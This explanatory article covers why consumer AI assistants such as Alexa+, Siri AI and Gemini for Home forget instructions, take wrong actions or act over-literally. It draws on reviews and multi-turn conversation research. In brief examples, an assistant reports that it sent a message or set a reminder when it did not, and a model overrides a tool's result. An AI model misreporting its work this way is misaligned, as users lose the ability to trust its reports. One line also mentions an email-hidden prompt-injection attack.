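# Why AI assistants fail at everyday tasks: forgotten instructions, wrong actions and over-literal execution

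## How an AI assistant turns a request into an action

An AI assistant is a consumer product in which a language model answers requests and can act through other software. People use these assistants to set timers, send messages, sort mail, shop and control the lights. The language model, a program trained to continue text, takes the request as input and generates both the replies and the commands. Amazon's Alexa+ and Apple's Siri AI are two examples. Amazon (2025) reports more than 600 million Alexa devices and says Alexa+ connects to tens of thousands of services and devices. Apple (2026) describes Siri AI finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email or drafting a new email.

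Earlier voice assistants matched speech against phrases that developers had to list in advance, according to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), whereas a language model accepts a request in whatever words the user chooses. The newer assistants can do far more, but they also fail in surprising ways. An assistant that handled a request well one day may ignore a rule the next, message the wrong person, or follow the words of a request in a way that defeats its purpose. Most of these failures are easier to understand after following a single request through the system.

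### One request, step by step

A user might say to a phone, "remind me to call the plumber when I get home". Products differ in how they handle such a request, and their makers publish only part of the design. But the developer guides of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the GPT and Claude models, describe much the same sequence of steps.

A voice assistant first has to process speech, and OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes several ways to do this. In a chained system, a speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a language model works on the text, and another program speaks the reply. Other systems feed the audio straight into a single model that interprets it, acts and answers aloud. In a newer design, GPT-Live, one model handles the conversation while a separate model in the background does the work. The chained system is the simplest to follow, but its language model receives only text,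 so if the recogniser writes "Palmer" for "plumber", the model cannot check the word against the sound.

The assistant's software then assembles everything the model will read. This text must fit into the context window, which limits how much a model can read at once, and the user's sentence is usually a small part of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the full list for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A general system message comes first, followed by descriptions of the available tools and the developer's instructions. The permission rules come next, then any instructions of the user's own and a note on the folder the agent is working in. The user's message comes last. Each message has a label that shows where it came from and how much weight it should have, with the developer's text ranking above the user's. A phone assistant would need a similar note on the date, time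 and place.

Saved memories, which are notes about a user that an assistant stores outside the conversation and brings back in later ones, go into the same window. Users can tell Alexa+ that their daughter is vegetarian, for example, and Amazon says it also picks up preferences from patterns in their behavior. For the plumber request, a useful saved memory might be the plumber's name or the user's home address.

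The model has to set a reminder on the phone, but it can only produce text. Amazon makes the same point about Alexa+: language models "don't inherently support APIs", the interfaces through which programs give one another commands, so the company built a layer to connect the two. The model acts through a tool call, a structured command that it writes and other software carries out. Developers describe each tool to the model by its name, its purpose and its parameters, which are the values a call must supply. OpenAI's *Function calling* uses the example of a weather tool with a parameter for the location. When a user asks about Paris, the model writes a call with "Paris" as the location, and the developer's application runs it and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees. The application then sends the question, the call and the result back to the model, which writes a sentence about the weather.

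For the plumber, an invented but realistic call would look like this:

`create_reminder({"text": "Call the plumber", "trigger": "arrive", "place": "home"})`

Apple lists Reminders among the apps in which Siri AI can act, and other developers open their apps to Siri through Apple's App Intents framework. In OpenAI's tool-calling scheme, the model's output determines by default whether to call a tool, which tool to call and how many calls to make.

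The reminders app runs the command and returns a result, also as text, such as a confirmation or an error code. The software adds this to the context window and runs the model again, and the model writes, "I'll remind you to call the plumber when you get home." The model generates this sentence as it does any other, by continuing the text in the window. The sentence is usually true because the confirmation comes just before it, but nothing in this process guarantees that it matches what the phone has stored. OpenAI's voice guide therefore tells developers to listen to the spoken confirmation and then check that the application saved the correct appointment.

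After that the language model has no further part in the matter. The reminders app watches the phone's location and rings at the door.

### What carries over from one turn to the next

Suppose the user adds, "Actually, make that the electrician." The model can interpret this only if the plumber request is still in its context window. OpenAI describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the software has to include the earlier messages with each new one. OpenAI can do this for developers, who then send only a reference to the earlier conversation, but the model still reads all of it and OpenAI still bills for all of it as input.

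Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the company trained the model on. Instructions, messages, documents, tool descriptions, tool results and the reply itself all count toward the window's limit. Anthropic's current models can read up to a million tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that software splits text into. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500 pages.

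A request about a plumber will not fill the context window, but an assistant that spends an afternoon opening emails and attachments may well fill it. When a session nears the limit, the software typically replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Even below the limit, the model may not use everything in the window, because Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows.

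Saved memory gets around the context window's limit by storing some text outside it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that save notes there and retrieve them later. If the software never saved a fact, or saved it but did not retrieve it this time, the model has no access to it, even if the user once stated it clearly.

### An output drawn by chance

A language model does not calculate one correct continuation. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. For a context $c$ and an output of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole output is

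$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose that, for the plumber reminder, the correct call has a probability of 0.97, a call that sets the reminder for six o'clock has 0.02, and a friendly reply with no call has 0.01. Out of a hundred users who say exactly the same thing in the same circumstances, about three would get the wrong result. Developers can reduce this variation by having the software always choose the most likely token, but that doesn't prevent errors when the most likely output is itself wrong. Amazon acknowledges in its account of Alexa+ that models often give different answers to the same question, and that this may be tolerable in a chat but not in a system that controls devices in someone's home.

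In the formula, the context $c$ includes any standing instruction, a rule that the user gives once and that should hold from then on, such as "ask me before deleting anything". While that rule is in the context window, the model is more likely to ask and less likely to delete something without approval, but the delete tool still works. Ruling out unapproved deletion requires ordinary code, for example code that removes the tool from the list the model may call.

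Ordinary code can also check the form of a tool call, and OpenAI recommends that developers always switch this check on. But a call can pass the check and still be wrong. *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Erik Meijer, describes a test in which a model was given a calculator and asked for the sum of the numbers from 10 down to 0. The model often skipped the calculator and did the sum itself. Sometimes it sent the calculator the expression "10+9+8+...+1+0", which met every formal requirement but was useless as arithmetic because of the dots. In another trial the tool returned 0 for 1+2, and the model ignored the result and reported 3. That helped the user, but a model that overrides a broken calculator can also override a working calendar. Current models probably handle sums like these better, but a form check would still accept "home"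 in the reminder tool, whichever house it points to.

### The agent cycle

The plumber request needs one tool call, but "Find an evening this week when Anna and I are both free, and book a table" needs several, and the later calls depend on the results of the earlier ones. An assistant that works this way is an agent. It repeats a cycle of reading, acting and reading the result until it judges the task done. Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

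In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call. The software runs each tool call, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. A single request can set off hundreds of calls. This cycle lets an agent recover from errors, because the model reads the error message and can try something different in the next call. But it can also carry mistakes forward. If the agent reads the wrong week of the calendar, that week stays in the text and the agent uses it to make the booking. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 98 percent of the time, all ten succeed only about 82 percent of the time.

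In Codex, the cycle ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The software then hands control back to the user. The basic cycle has no separate step for checking that the file exists, though a developer can add one. This check matters more when people supervise the work less. Amazon's example for Alexa+ is an oven repair that the assistant arranges on the web with "no need to supervise or intervene".

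### What counts as a reliability failure

A reliability failure occurs when an assistant fails at a legitimate task that it can often do. This definition follows the approach of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study that borrows its concepts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Besides good average performance, engineers in those fields want a system to behave the same way each time, cope with small disturbances, fail predictably and do limited damage when it fails. The study treats these qualities as separate from capability. It tested 15 models repeatedly on the same tasks and found that agents were often inconsistent on tasks they could solve.

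Lacking an ability is a different problem from being unreliable. If an assistant has no tool for the garage door, "open the garage" fails every time, and the user soon stops asking. People are more likely to rely on an assistant that opens it nine times out of ten.

A factual error in an answer differs from a failed action, although one can lead to the other. If an assistant wrongly says that a plumber is open on Sundays, that is a factual error, and it becomes a failed action once the assistant schedules the call for Sunday. Rabanser and colleagues define failure more broadly and include a New York City chatbot that gave illegal advice to businesses. For everyday assistants, the distinction makes sense because a user can check an answer before relying on it, while a message to the wrong person has already been sent.

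The definition excludes attacks, as the Princeton study's does, because reliability failures can happen without anyone causing them on purpose. An example of an attack is a stranger hiding text in an email to make the assistant forward private mail.

### Three families of failure

The failures of everyday assistants fall into three broad families, and an invented case of each will help to tell them apart.

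- **Forgotten instructions.** A user says "ask me before deleting anything" and sets the assistant to sorting mail. An hour later it deletes forty newsletters without a question.
- **Wrong actions.** A user asks the assistant to text Anna that dinner is at eight. The message goes to a different Anna in the contacts, and the assistant reports that Anna now knows.
- **Over-literal execution**, which means doing what the words say while missing the purpose that a person would have understood. A user with a fever says "cancel everything tomorrow", and the assistant cancels the doctor's appointment along with the meetings.

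All of these failures can occur with the plumber request. The software can leave out an instruction when it assembles the context window. For example, the user may have asked last week for household reminders to go on the list shared with a partner. If neither the conversation nor a saved memory includes that rule, the model writes a call for the private list. Even if the rule is in the window, it may have too little effect on the output when it is among pages of other text.

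The model can go wrong when it makes the tool call. For example, it might set a reminder for six o'clock instead of for when the user gets home, or use an old address for "home". It can also go wrong when it reports back to the user, by writing "I'll remind you" without having called the tool that sets the reminder.

Over-literal execution also occurs at the tool call, but here the call does exactly what the user asked. The reminder to call the plumber goes off when the user gets home, but by then it is eleven at night and no plumber answers. A human assistant who knew the user would be home late would probably have suggested calling at four. The model could have done so only if the evening's plans were in its context window or if it had first made a call to look them up.

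Several of these failures look identical to the user. When the phone stays silent, the user cannot tell whether the address was wrong or the model never wrote the tool call. Telling them apart requires a record of each step, which is why OpenAI advises developers who test voice assistants to save the audio, the tool results and the state of the application afterwards.

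## Tests of Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri AI on ordinary tasks

Amazon, Google and Apple have begun to replace their older voice assistants with ones built on language models. Amazon began rolling out Alexa+ in March 2025, Google then brought Gemini for Home to its smart speakers, and Apple released Siri AI in September 2026. Most of the public evidence on how these products handle timers, messages and shopping comes from journalists and bloggers who used them at home and wrote down what happened. One of the few who kept count of the results is David Pogue, an American technology journalist who tested both Alexa+ and Siri AI.

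### Pogue's 135 tasks for Alexa+

Pogue's *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* (August 2026) describes a filmed session in which he gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, of which it got about half right. Amazon lent him an 11-inch Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen, and he set it up with his own thermostats, doorbell cameras, speakers and accounts. He based many of the tasks on a page where Amazon suggests more than fifty things to try.

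Alexa+ did best with the calendar. It could tell him what he had on Monday, and it moved a board meeting from Tuesday to Friday at three. He also used it to order an Uber to Grand Central Terminal, choosing the type of car and confirming the trip. It handled most factual questions well too. When he needed to be in New York by 11:30, it found a 9:57 train from Bridgeport that would arrive at 11:21.

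Alexa+ did badly at shopping on Amazon, even though Amazon makes it. It quoted $639 for a laptop while displaying a price of $696. When Pogue asked for gift ideas for a son who was turning 21 and liked video games and soccer, it showed him presents for women. Amazon also owns the doorbell brand Ring, but Alexa+ overlooked a large box that had arrived the day before and told Pogue he needed a Ring subscription, which he already had. It could read the temperature from his thermostats but not change it. When he asked for a video about a type of bicycle valve, it brought up three videos about the war in Iran. He also had trouble with music, and Alexa+ misheard "ASAP", one of the four answers it had just offered him.

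Some of Amazon's own suggestions did not work at all. Pogue tried four times to have Alexa+ make a podcast episode, and it failed each time. Another suggestion involved texting a friend, but Alexa+ could not yet send texts. His total therefore appears to include missing features as well as unreliable ones.

The strangest exchange came when Pogue ordered food. Alexa+ told him that a restaurant called Little Thai Kitchen was open for delivery on two services, Grubhub and Uber Eats, and he answered "Grubhub". Alexa+ repeated that the restaurant was on both services and had begun to ask which one he wanted when he interrupted with "Grubhub!" It gave the same information a third time and asked again which he would prefer. Pogue replied that he preferred Grubhub and had now said so twice. Alexa+ answered that it would use Grubhub, then added that the restaurant was available on both services. He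 told it twice more to use Grubhub. In the last reply he records, Alexa+ again says that both services carry the restaurant, then says it will use Grubhub for the order.

Mishearing cannot explain the whole loop, because the later replies name the right service. The transcript fits two other explanations. The software handling the order may have failed to register his choice and kept prompting for it, whatever the language model wrote, or the model itself may have kept returning to the question.

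Pogue sent Amazon a list of the problems, and its engineers reviewed his Alexa+ history with his permission. Amazon said in a statement that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having". It also said that it had started fixing several of the bugs and was looking into others, and that customers were using Alexa+ more and giving increasingly positive feedback. Amazon may be right about most customers, but it gave no success rate in the statement.

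How far does "about half" generalise? If Pogue had drawn 135 tasks at random from everything people ask of Alexa+, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{135}} \approx 0.08$$

and the true rate would probably lie between 42 and 58 percent. But he didn't draw them at random. Amazon's list leans towards novelties, and an ordinary household probably asks for more timers and fewer podcasts. The failures were not independent of each other either, since several of those with music went back to a single fault in how Alexa+ had registered his Spotify account. The half is a fair summary of his session and a poor estimate for anyone else's kitchen.

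### Kinder reviews of Alexa+

Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* is the closest thing to a test by a consumer organisation, and it is much more favourable. Its writer, Dan Wroclawski, used Alexa+ from October 2025 on an Echo Show he already owned. He did not run a fixed list of tasks or calculate a success rate.

Alexa+ followed a fairly awkward instruction to add an event to his calendar for the first and third Tuesday of every month, and it booked a table at an Italian restaurant. It switched on the right lamp when he asked for "the light over the sink", and it started the bathroom fan when he remarked that the room was damp. When he asked in one sentence for backyard lights that come on if a camera detects motion in the middle of the night, Alexa+ set up the automation to run between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It also understood his five-year-old son,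 whom the old Alexa had regularly failed to understand because he paused and repeated words.

When Wroclawski ordered an Uber, the same kind of task that had gone smoothly for Pogue, Alexa+ got both the pick-up address and the destination wrong. He suspected he had entered his home address incorrectly, but when he asked for it, Alexa+ gave the correct one, so the system had the right address and did not use it in the order. Alexa+ also failed for weeks to recognise a motorised curtain he had added to the app, then one day began to control it. At first it retrieved his stored recipe perfectly, but two weeks later it needed extra prompting to find it.

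Tom's Guide's *I upgraded to Alexa+ for my busy family* covers one week of use by a family of five during the early-access period. The reviewer praised how Alexa+ handled follow-up questions and loosely worded commands for the lights, and how it took her child's soccer game into account when suggesting a time to exercise. But she had to repeat herself several times in a quiet room, and Alexa+ gave her wrong cinema prices and restaurant hours. A week is long enough to find out whether an assistant understands a family's speech, but too short to reveal a fault like the one with the recipe, which took two weeks to appear.

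More recent reviews reached similar verdicts. Journal du Net's *Alexa+* (2026), written as Amazon prepared to open the service to the French public in November, found the assistant clearly more intelligent but still a little slow. For *J'ai confié mes petites corvées à l'IA pour gagner du temps*, Grumiaux (2026) gave household chores to Alexa+ and Siri AI and concluded that the time saved depends heavily on how much work they leave for the user afterwards.

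### Siri AI since its release

Pogue ran 125 tests on Siri AI when Apple released it, after using the trial version all summer. Only a handful failed, according to *À travers ces 125 tests, découvrez un aperçu* (Lefebvre, 2026). Siri AI found a loyalty number in an old text message and a driving licence number that existed only in a photo in his notes. It added up six invoices and used a calendar entry and the estimated travel time to work out when he should leave for a wedding. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed that it "really works" and took the failures as a sign that Apple needs to connect it to more apps, including Health.

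The same reviewer tested a similar number of tasks on Alexa+ and Siri AI in the same season and got very different results, which makes it harder to attribute his Alexa+ result to a dislike of assistants. The results don't show which product is better, because the task lists were different. Many of the Siri requests that Lefebvre describes were for facts in the user's own mail, messages or photos, and a wrong search does less harm than a wrong order. Many of the Alexa+ requests depended on other companies' services and on devices around the house.

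Pogue's follow-up, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), logs 24 hectic hours that he chose to show what Siri AI could do. It gave him his flight time while his hands were full, found his hotel membership number while he stood at the front desk and sent a photo to his wife. It could not find his photo with Apple's Tim Cook, although it found pictures of him at Apple's headquarters. When he was very hungry in Austin and asked for the closest food of any kind, it directed him to a vending machine 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building.

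*Siri Successes and Failures* (2026), a log by the podcaster podfeet, is more useful for judging reliability because she makes the same requests again and again. On long walks she often asks for a reminder to look something up when she gets home. Siri AI usually creates one that goes off when she arrives. Sometimes it tells her to unlock her iPhone first, even though she is wearing an unlocked Apple Watch, and she could find no pattern in when this happens. Siri AI also usually sends the messages she dictates through Telegram, a messaging app, but it had recently started to reply occasionally that it couldn't. Her garage door opens five to ten seconds after Siri AI recognises the command.

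Siri AI was capable of the task in the first two problems, since the same request had worked on other walks. The language model may not have caused them. The prompt to unlock the phone could come from an ordinary security check that depends on the state of the phone or the watch. Siri AI also succeeded at specific tasks for podfeet. It told her the pick-up date of an order, and it displayed a hotel's confirmation number while her call to the hotel was still ringing.

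In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) reports that she opens Siri, sees the indicator and makes her request, but nothing happens. This occurs often enough that she calls it a trend. Siri AI also tends to answer from her iPhone when she is speaking to her watch. She reports, however, that it found her vacation dates in her email and a friend's message confirming that the airport transfer is free.

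Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls Siri AI capable but reports that it takes several seconds to pause audio. Singh (2026), in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, tested it in India on tasks that required it to take action. It added and managed entries in his to-do app without him having to name the app each time, and it put groceries in a shopping cart.

Reviews of the trial versions had found similar results. In June Cult of Mac repeated three demonstrations from Apple's launch event with the reviewer's own data, and nearly all the tests matched Apple's examples. In July Techlicious tested follow-up requests by having Siri turn on a 7:30 alarm, asking what other alarms were set around that time, and then telling it to turn those on too, which it did. But a couple of the features Apple had promoted most were disappointing.

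### Gemini for Home

Gemini for Home had the rougher start. At launch, Google acknowledged confusion between 5 p.m. and 5 a.m. alarms in the product's FAQ, according to KnowTechie's *Google's new Gemini assistant is here*. In a week of use described in SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?*, Gemini sometimes controlled the lights more precisely than the old system but also made false statements about the reviewer's bulbs.

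Gemini for Home had particular trouble with two-part requests. When an Android Authority reviewer asked it to turn off a light and give the forecast, it refused to give the forecast. Another time, it gave the forecast but refused to check for active timers. The reviewer estimated that it carried out such requests correctly about half the time. Another Android Authority writer, who owns several speakers and makes 10 to 15 requests a day, estimated that the closest speaker answers two or three of them. Sometimes all the speakers listen but none replies. Both estimates are impressions, not counts, but reviews of Gemini for Home offer few other figures.

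Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)*, based on a couple of months of use, found Gemini slower than its predecessor and not always more accurate. PiunikaWeb (2026) gathered user complaints in April about lists, timers and multi-step commands. Because these come from people who chose to complain, they help identify problems but don't show how many households have them.

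Gizmodo's mixed review of the free version liked being able to turn off every light in the home except the ones the user names. *Google Home Speaker Review: Leading the Pack, Again* describes a house with two thermostats, where a single casual sentence set both to 75 degrees. Earlier, when the reviewer asked Gemini to turn on the air conditioning, it started the upstairs unit without asking which one the reviewer meant. Doud's (2026) *Google Home Speaker Review* has the headline "Solid, Dependable, And Slow".

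Google has been fixing some of these problems. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, reports a November update that speeds up common commands and fixes two faults. Gemini would occasionally lose the context of a conversation, so a user who had just switched off the living room lights could not simply ask to turn them back on. It would also reply that nothing was playing when asked to stop the music. Google itself confirmed both faults, which is stronger evidence than a review. Keverenge also notes that some users have started to like the assistant more.

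### The reported failures by family

The table sorts the clearest cases by what the user saw. It lists refusals and failures to respond under wrong actions because the assistant could have done what the user asked but didn't.

| Family | Alexa+ | Siri AI | Gemini for Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten instructions | Pogue: keeps asking which delivery service to use. Consumer Reports: loses track of a stored recipe | None in these reviews | Keverenge: loses track of which lights the user meant |
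| Wrong actions | Consumer Reports: orders a ride with both addresses wrong. Pogue: shows women's gifts for a son | podfeet: sometimes refuses a reminder or a message. Persaud: goes silent after a request | KnowTechie: confuses 5 p.m. with 5 a.m. Android Authority: drops half of a two-part command |
| Over-literal execution | Pogue: recommends walking to a car wash | Pogue: finds the nearest food behind a locked door | None in these reviews |

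Wrong actions are the easiest failures to find in these reviews, perhaps partly because they are the easiest to notice. Forgotten instructions show up only in a longer session or on a second visit, and most reviewers test one request at a time. Some cases could also be classified differently. The Grubhub loop looks like forgetting, but the ordering software may have failed to register the answer.

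### How often the assistants fail

None of the three companies appears to publish a success rate for its assistant, but one internal Apple figure has leaked. Willison (2025) quotes the journalist Mark Gurman's report of a March 2025 meeting at which the head of Siri said Apple had delayed a set of new features because they worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent, if failures are independent, a person who makes ten requests a day has about an 11 percent chance of getting through the day without a failure ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). At two-thirds, the chance is below 2 percent. These figures indicate what level of reliability Apple considered too low for release, but they don't show how reliable Siri AI is now, since it came out eighteen months later.

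Reviews are good evidence that a failure happens and of what it looks like to the user. Pogue's session is on film, and podfeet quotes the replies she received. But reviews don't show how often typical users encounter these failures. Reviewers choose requests that will make an article and rarely report routine successes, such as a timer that rang on time. They also tend to own more speakers, watches and connected devices than most people. Reviews can also make an assistant look more reliable than it is, as when Cult of Mac repeats demonstrations that Apple had picked for its own launch. Since the companies keep changing the software, a complaint from April may no longer hold in December. Reviewers can seldom identify the internal cause of a failure because they have no record of each step.

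A survey can at least reach people who don't write reviews. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers interviews with 80,508 users of its Claude assistant, in 159 countries, during one week of December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and other Claude-based programs sorted the answers. One question was whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's values. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7 percent, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9 percent. People could raise several concerns and raised 2.3 on average.

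Anthropic also counted what people mentioned at any point in the interview, and 37 percent described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions. Of those, 79 percent had experienced it first-hand. Anthropic compared five benefits with matching harms, and better decision-making was the only benefit that fewer people mentioned than its matching harm, unreliability.

The respondents, all active Claude users, were talking about AI in general. Anthropic notes that they had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. The category covers invented facts, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of checking, which are mostly faults in answers. It would probably also include a reminder that never goes off, but the published figures do not separate failed actions from wrong answers.

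## Why instructions lose force in a long conversation

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a week of meals for her family and adds "no nuts". Over the next dozen messages she sets a budget, asks for packed lunches, rules out fish on Mondays and pastes in some recipes she likes. In turn 14 she asks for a quick salad for Thursday, and the assistant suggests one with toasted walnuts. The conversation still fits in the context window, so the software has not cut or summarised any of it, and "no nuts" is still in the model's input when it suggests the walnuts.

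An instruction can lose force in at least four ways. It may be too far back, with pages of newer text competing with it. It may sit in a part of the context window that models use poorly. There may be too many instructions for the model to follow them all. Or the model may have made a wrong assumption early on and built on it. For example, it may have applied "no nuts" only to the packed lunches, since many schools ban nuts, and marked only the lunches as nut-free in every plan since then.

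### Requests delivered in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on long conversations, which is mainly about assumptions that models make early on. The experiment gave language models requests they usually handle well, but revealed each request bit by bit. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, named it an outstanding paper.

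Laban and colleagues split about 600 requests into pieces, each sent as a separate message. A language model proposed the pieces, and two of the researchers checked them. The first piece always gave the overall goal, and each later one added a detail. One request was for a Spotify playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the split version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then for Taylor Swift songs, then for some Maroon 5, and explains how to divide the time only in the last two messages.

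Each model received every request in three forms: the original in one message, all the pieces as a list in one message, and one piece per turn. The list was a control, because its scores would also have dropped if cutting up a request had lost information. In the turn-by-turn form, another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose the piece that best fitted the conversation so far, for instance to answer a question from the assistant. The software scored every complete answer and counted only the best one, which favoured the turn-by-turn conversations because they allowed several attempts.

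The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, making tool calls, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. With 15 models and ten runs of each request in each form, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores averaged 39 percent lower when requests came turn by turn than when the same requests came in one message, and every model did worse on every task. Scores for the list averaged 95 percent of the original level, so cutting up the requests explains little of the loss. On tool calls, the task closest to what a home assistant does, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7 to 62.9 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3.

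An average can fall because a model has lost the ability to do some tasks or because it does them less dependably. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues defined two measures on the scores $S$ from repeated runs of one request:

$$A^{90} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U^{90}_{10} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, $A$, is roughly the score in the model's best runs, and unreliability, $U$, is the gap between its best and worst runs. A model that always solves six requests out of ten and never solves the other four has an average of 60, an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Another model might solve nine of the ten requests, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten. Its average is also about 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

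Aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent when the requests arrived in pieces. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same request averaged about 50 points. The models could still do most of the tasks, but users could no longer count on them to do so.

The transcripts suggest that early answers caused much of the problem. In the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. To answer early, the model had to guess details that the user had not given yet, and it often kept its guesses after the user supplied the real details. Its answers also got longer with each attempt, until the last were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the complete requests. The link between early answers and lower scores is only a correlation, since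 the problems that drew early answers may also have been harder.

Repeating what the user had said earlier helped, but not enough. Laban and colleagues tested this with two models on four of the tasks, repeating all of the user's earlier information either once at the end or in every turn.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| List of pieces, one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
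| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, everything repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. Repeating the pieces in every turn recovered 18 percent for GPT-4o and 31 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but this method is more practical because it doesn't require predicting which turn will be the last. GPT-4o's score with everything repeated at the end also helps explain the failure. It was 14 points lower than its score on the list, even though the final message contained everything in the list. The difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong answers.

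In the conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues report that warning the model in advance about incomplete requests improved scores by only about 1 percent. They note that, apart from the summaries, most conversations fit within 8,000 tokens. Current models can read a hundred times as much, so length is a poor explanation for the drop.

The effect has limits. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document a few sentences at a time, neither did noticeably worse than when given the whole document at once, because each turn was a separate small task. Similarly, a user who asks for a series of unrelated recipes is less exposed to the effect than one who keeps revising the same weekly plan.

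The 39 percent is also not an estimate for real users. Laban and colleagues think it is probably too low, since real users are messier and may never supply every detail. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption. Most people who received a playlist of the wrong length would say so, which makes the simulation harder than a real conversation in this respect. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

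### Where the effect stands on newer models

Newer models still show the effect, though some show less of it. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of the models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

Liu and colleagues, whose version revealed the pieces in a natural order, found a larger drop. GPT-5.2's score fell from over 90 on four tasks to 48.5, and on tool calls it fell from 90.2 to 35.6. In the most recent comparison, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on all six tasks. Grok 4.5 had the best score on complete requests but lost 16 points out of 100, more than the 14 GPT-5.6 Luna lost. The much older GPT-4o lost 19.

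How much newer models improve also depends on what the conversation requires. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points of accuracy when the possible answers to a question arrived over several turns, while GPT-4o lost 16.8. But GPT-5.2's rate of declining to answer fell by 29.5 points when it had to defend that decision in later turns.

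Liu and colleagues disagree with Laban's group about the cause. They think the requests are unclear, and that a model fills in missing details with what an average user would want. They gave GPT-4o-mini a memory tool that retrieves facts from earlier turns, and its score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. When a separate model rewrote the conversation as one clear request, the score rose to 73.9. The small gain from the memory tool is good evidence against simple forgetting. The gain from rewriting is harder to interpret, because the rewritten request also leaves out the assistant's earlier answers, so it may work for the reason Laban's group gave.

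Li and colleagues tested that explanation directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced all the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores for tool calls rose by 22 points, while scores for code fell by 13, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51 percent of the failures became successes and 15 percent of the successes became failures. Filler of the same length as the original replies worked equally well, so the benefit did not come from shortening the text.

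Some of those failures would have become successes on a rerun. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, and the edited versions still scored 36 points higher than plain reruns. They also replaced one reply at a time in 157 selected failed conversations, and changing a single reply turned 76 of them into successes. Their method inflates that figure, because they tried about six replies per conversation and one success was enough.

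Training can remove much of the problem, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models to hold back or ask when details were missing, and then to match their own answers to complete requests. On maths problems split across several messages, the models reached 92 to 100 percent of their original single-message scores. They already had the ability, which fits the finding that reliability falls far more than aptitude.

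### Length and distance

The salad request came after many pages of other text, and length can do harm even when nobody has made a wrong assumption. Language models weigh earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Attention weights add up to a fixed total, so new text can dilute an old rule. If "no nuts" takes up four tokens, and each counts 50 times as much as an ordinary token, the rule gets 20 percent of the weight among 800 ordinary tokens but only about 1 percent among 20,000. Real models run many of these calculations side by side, and training can teach them to score a rule higher when it matters, so dilution does not have to make a model break the rule.

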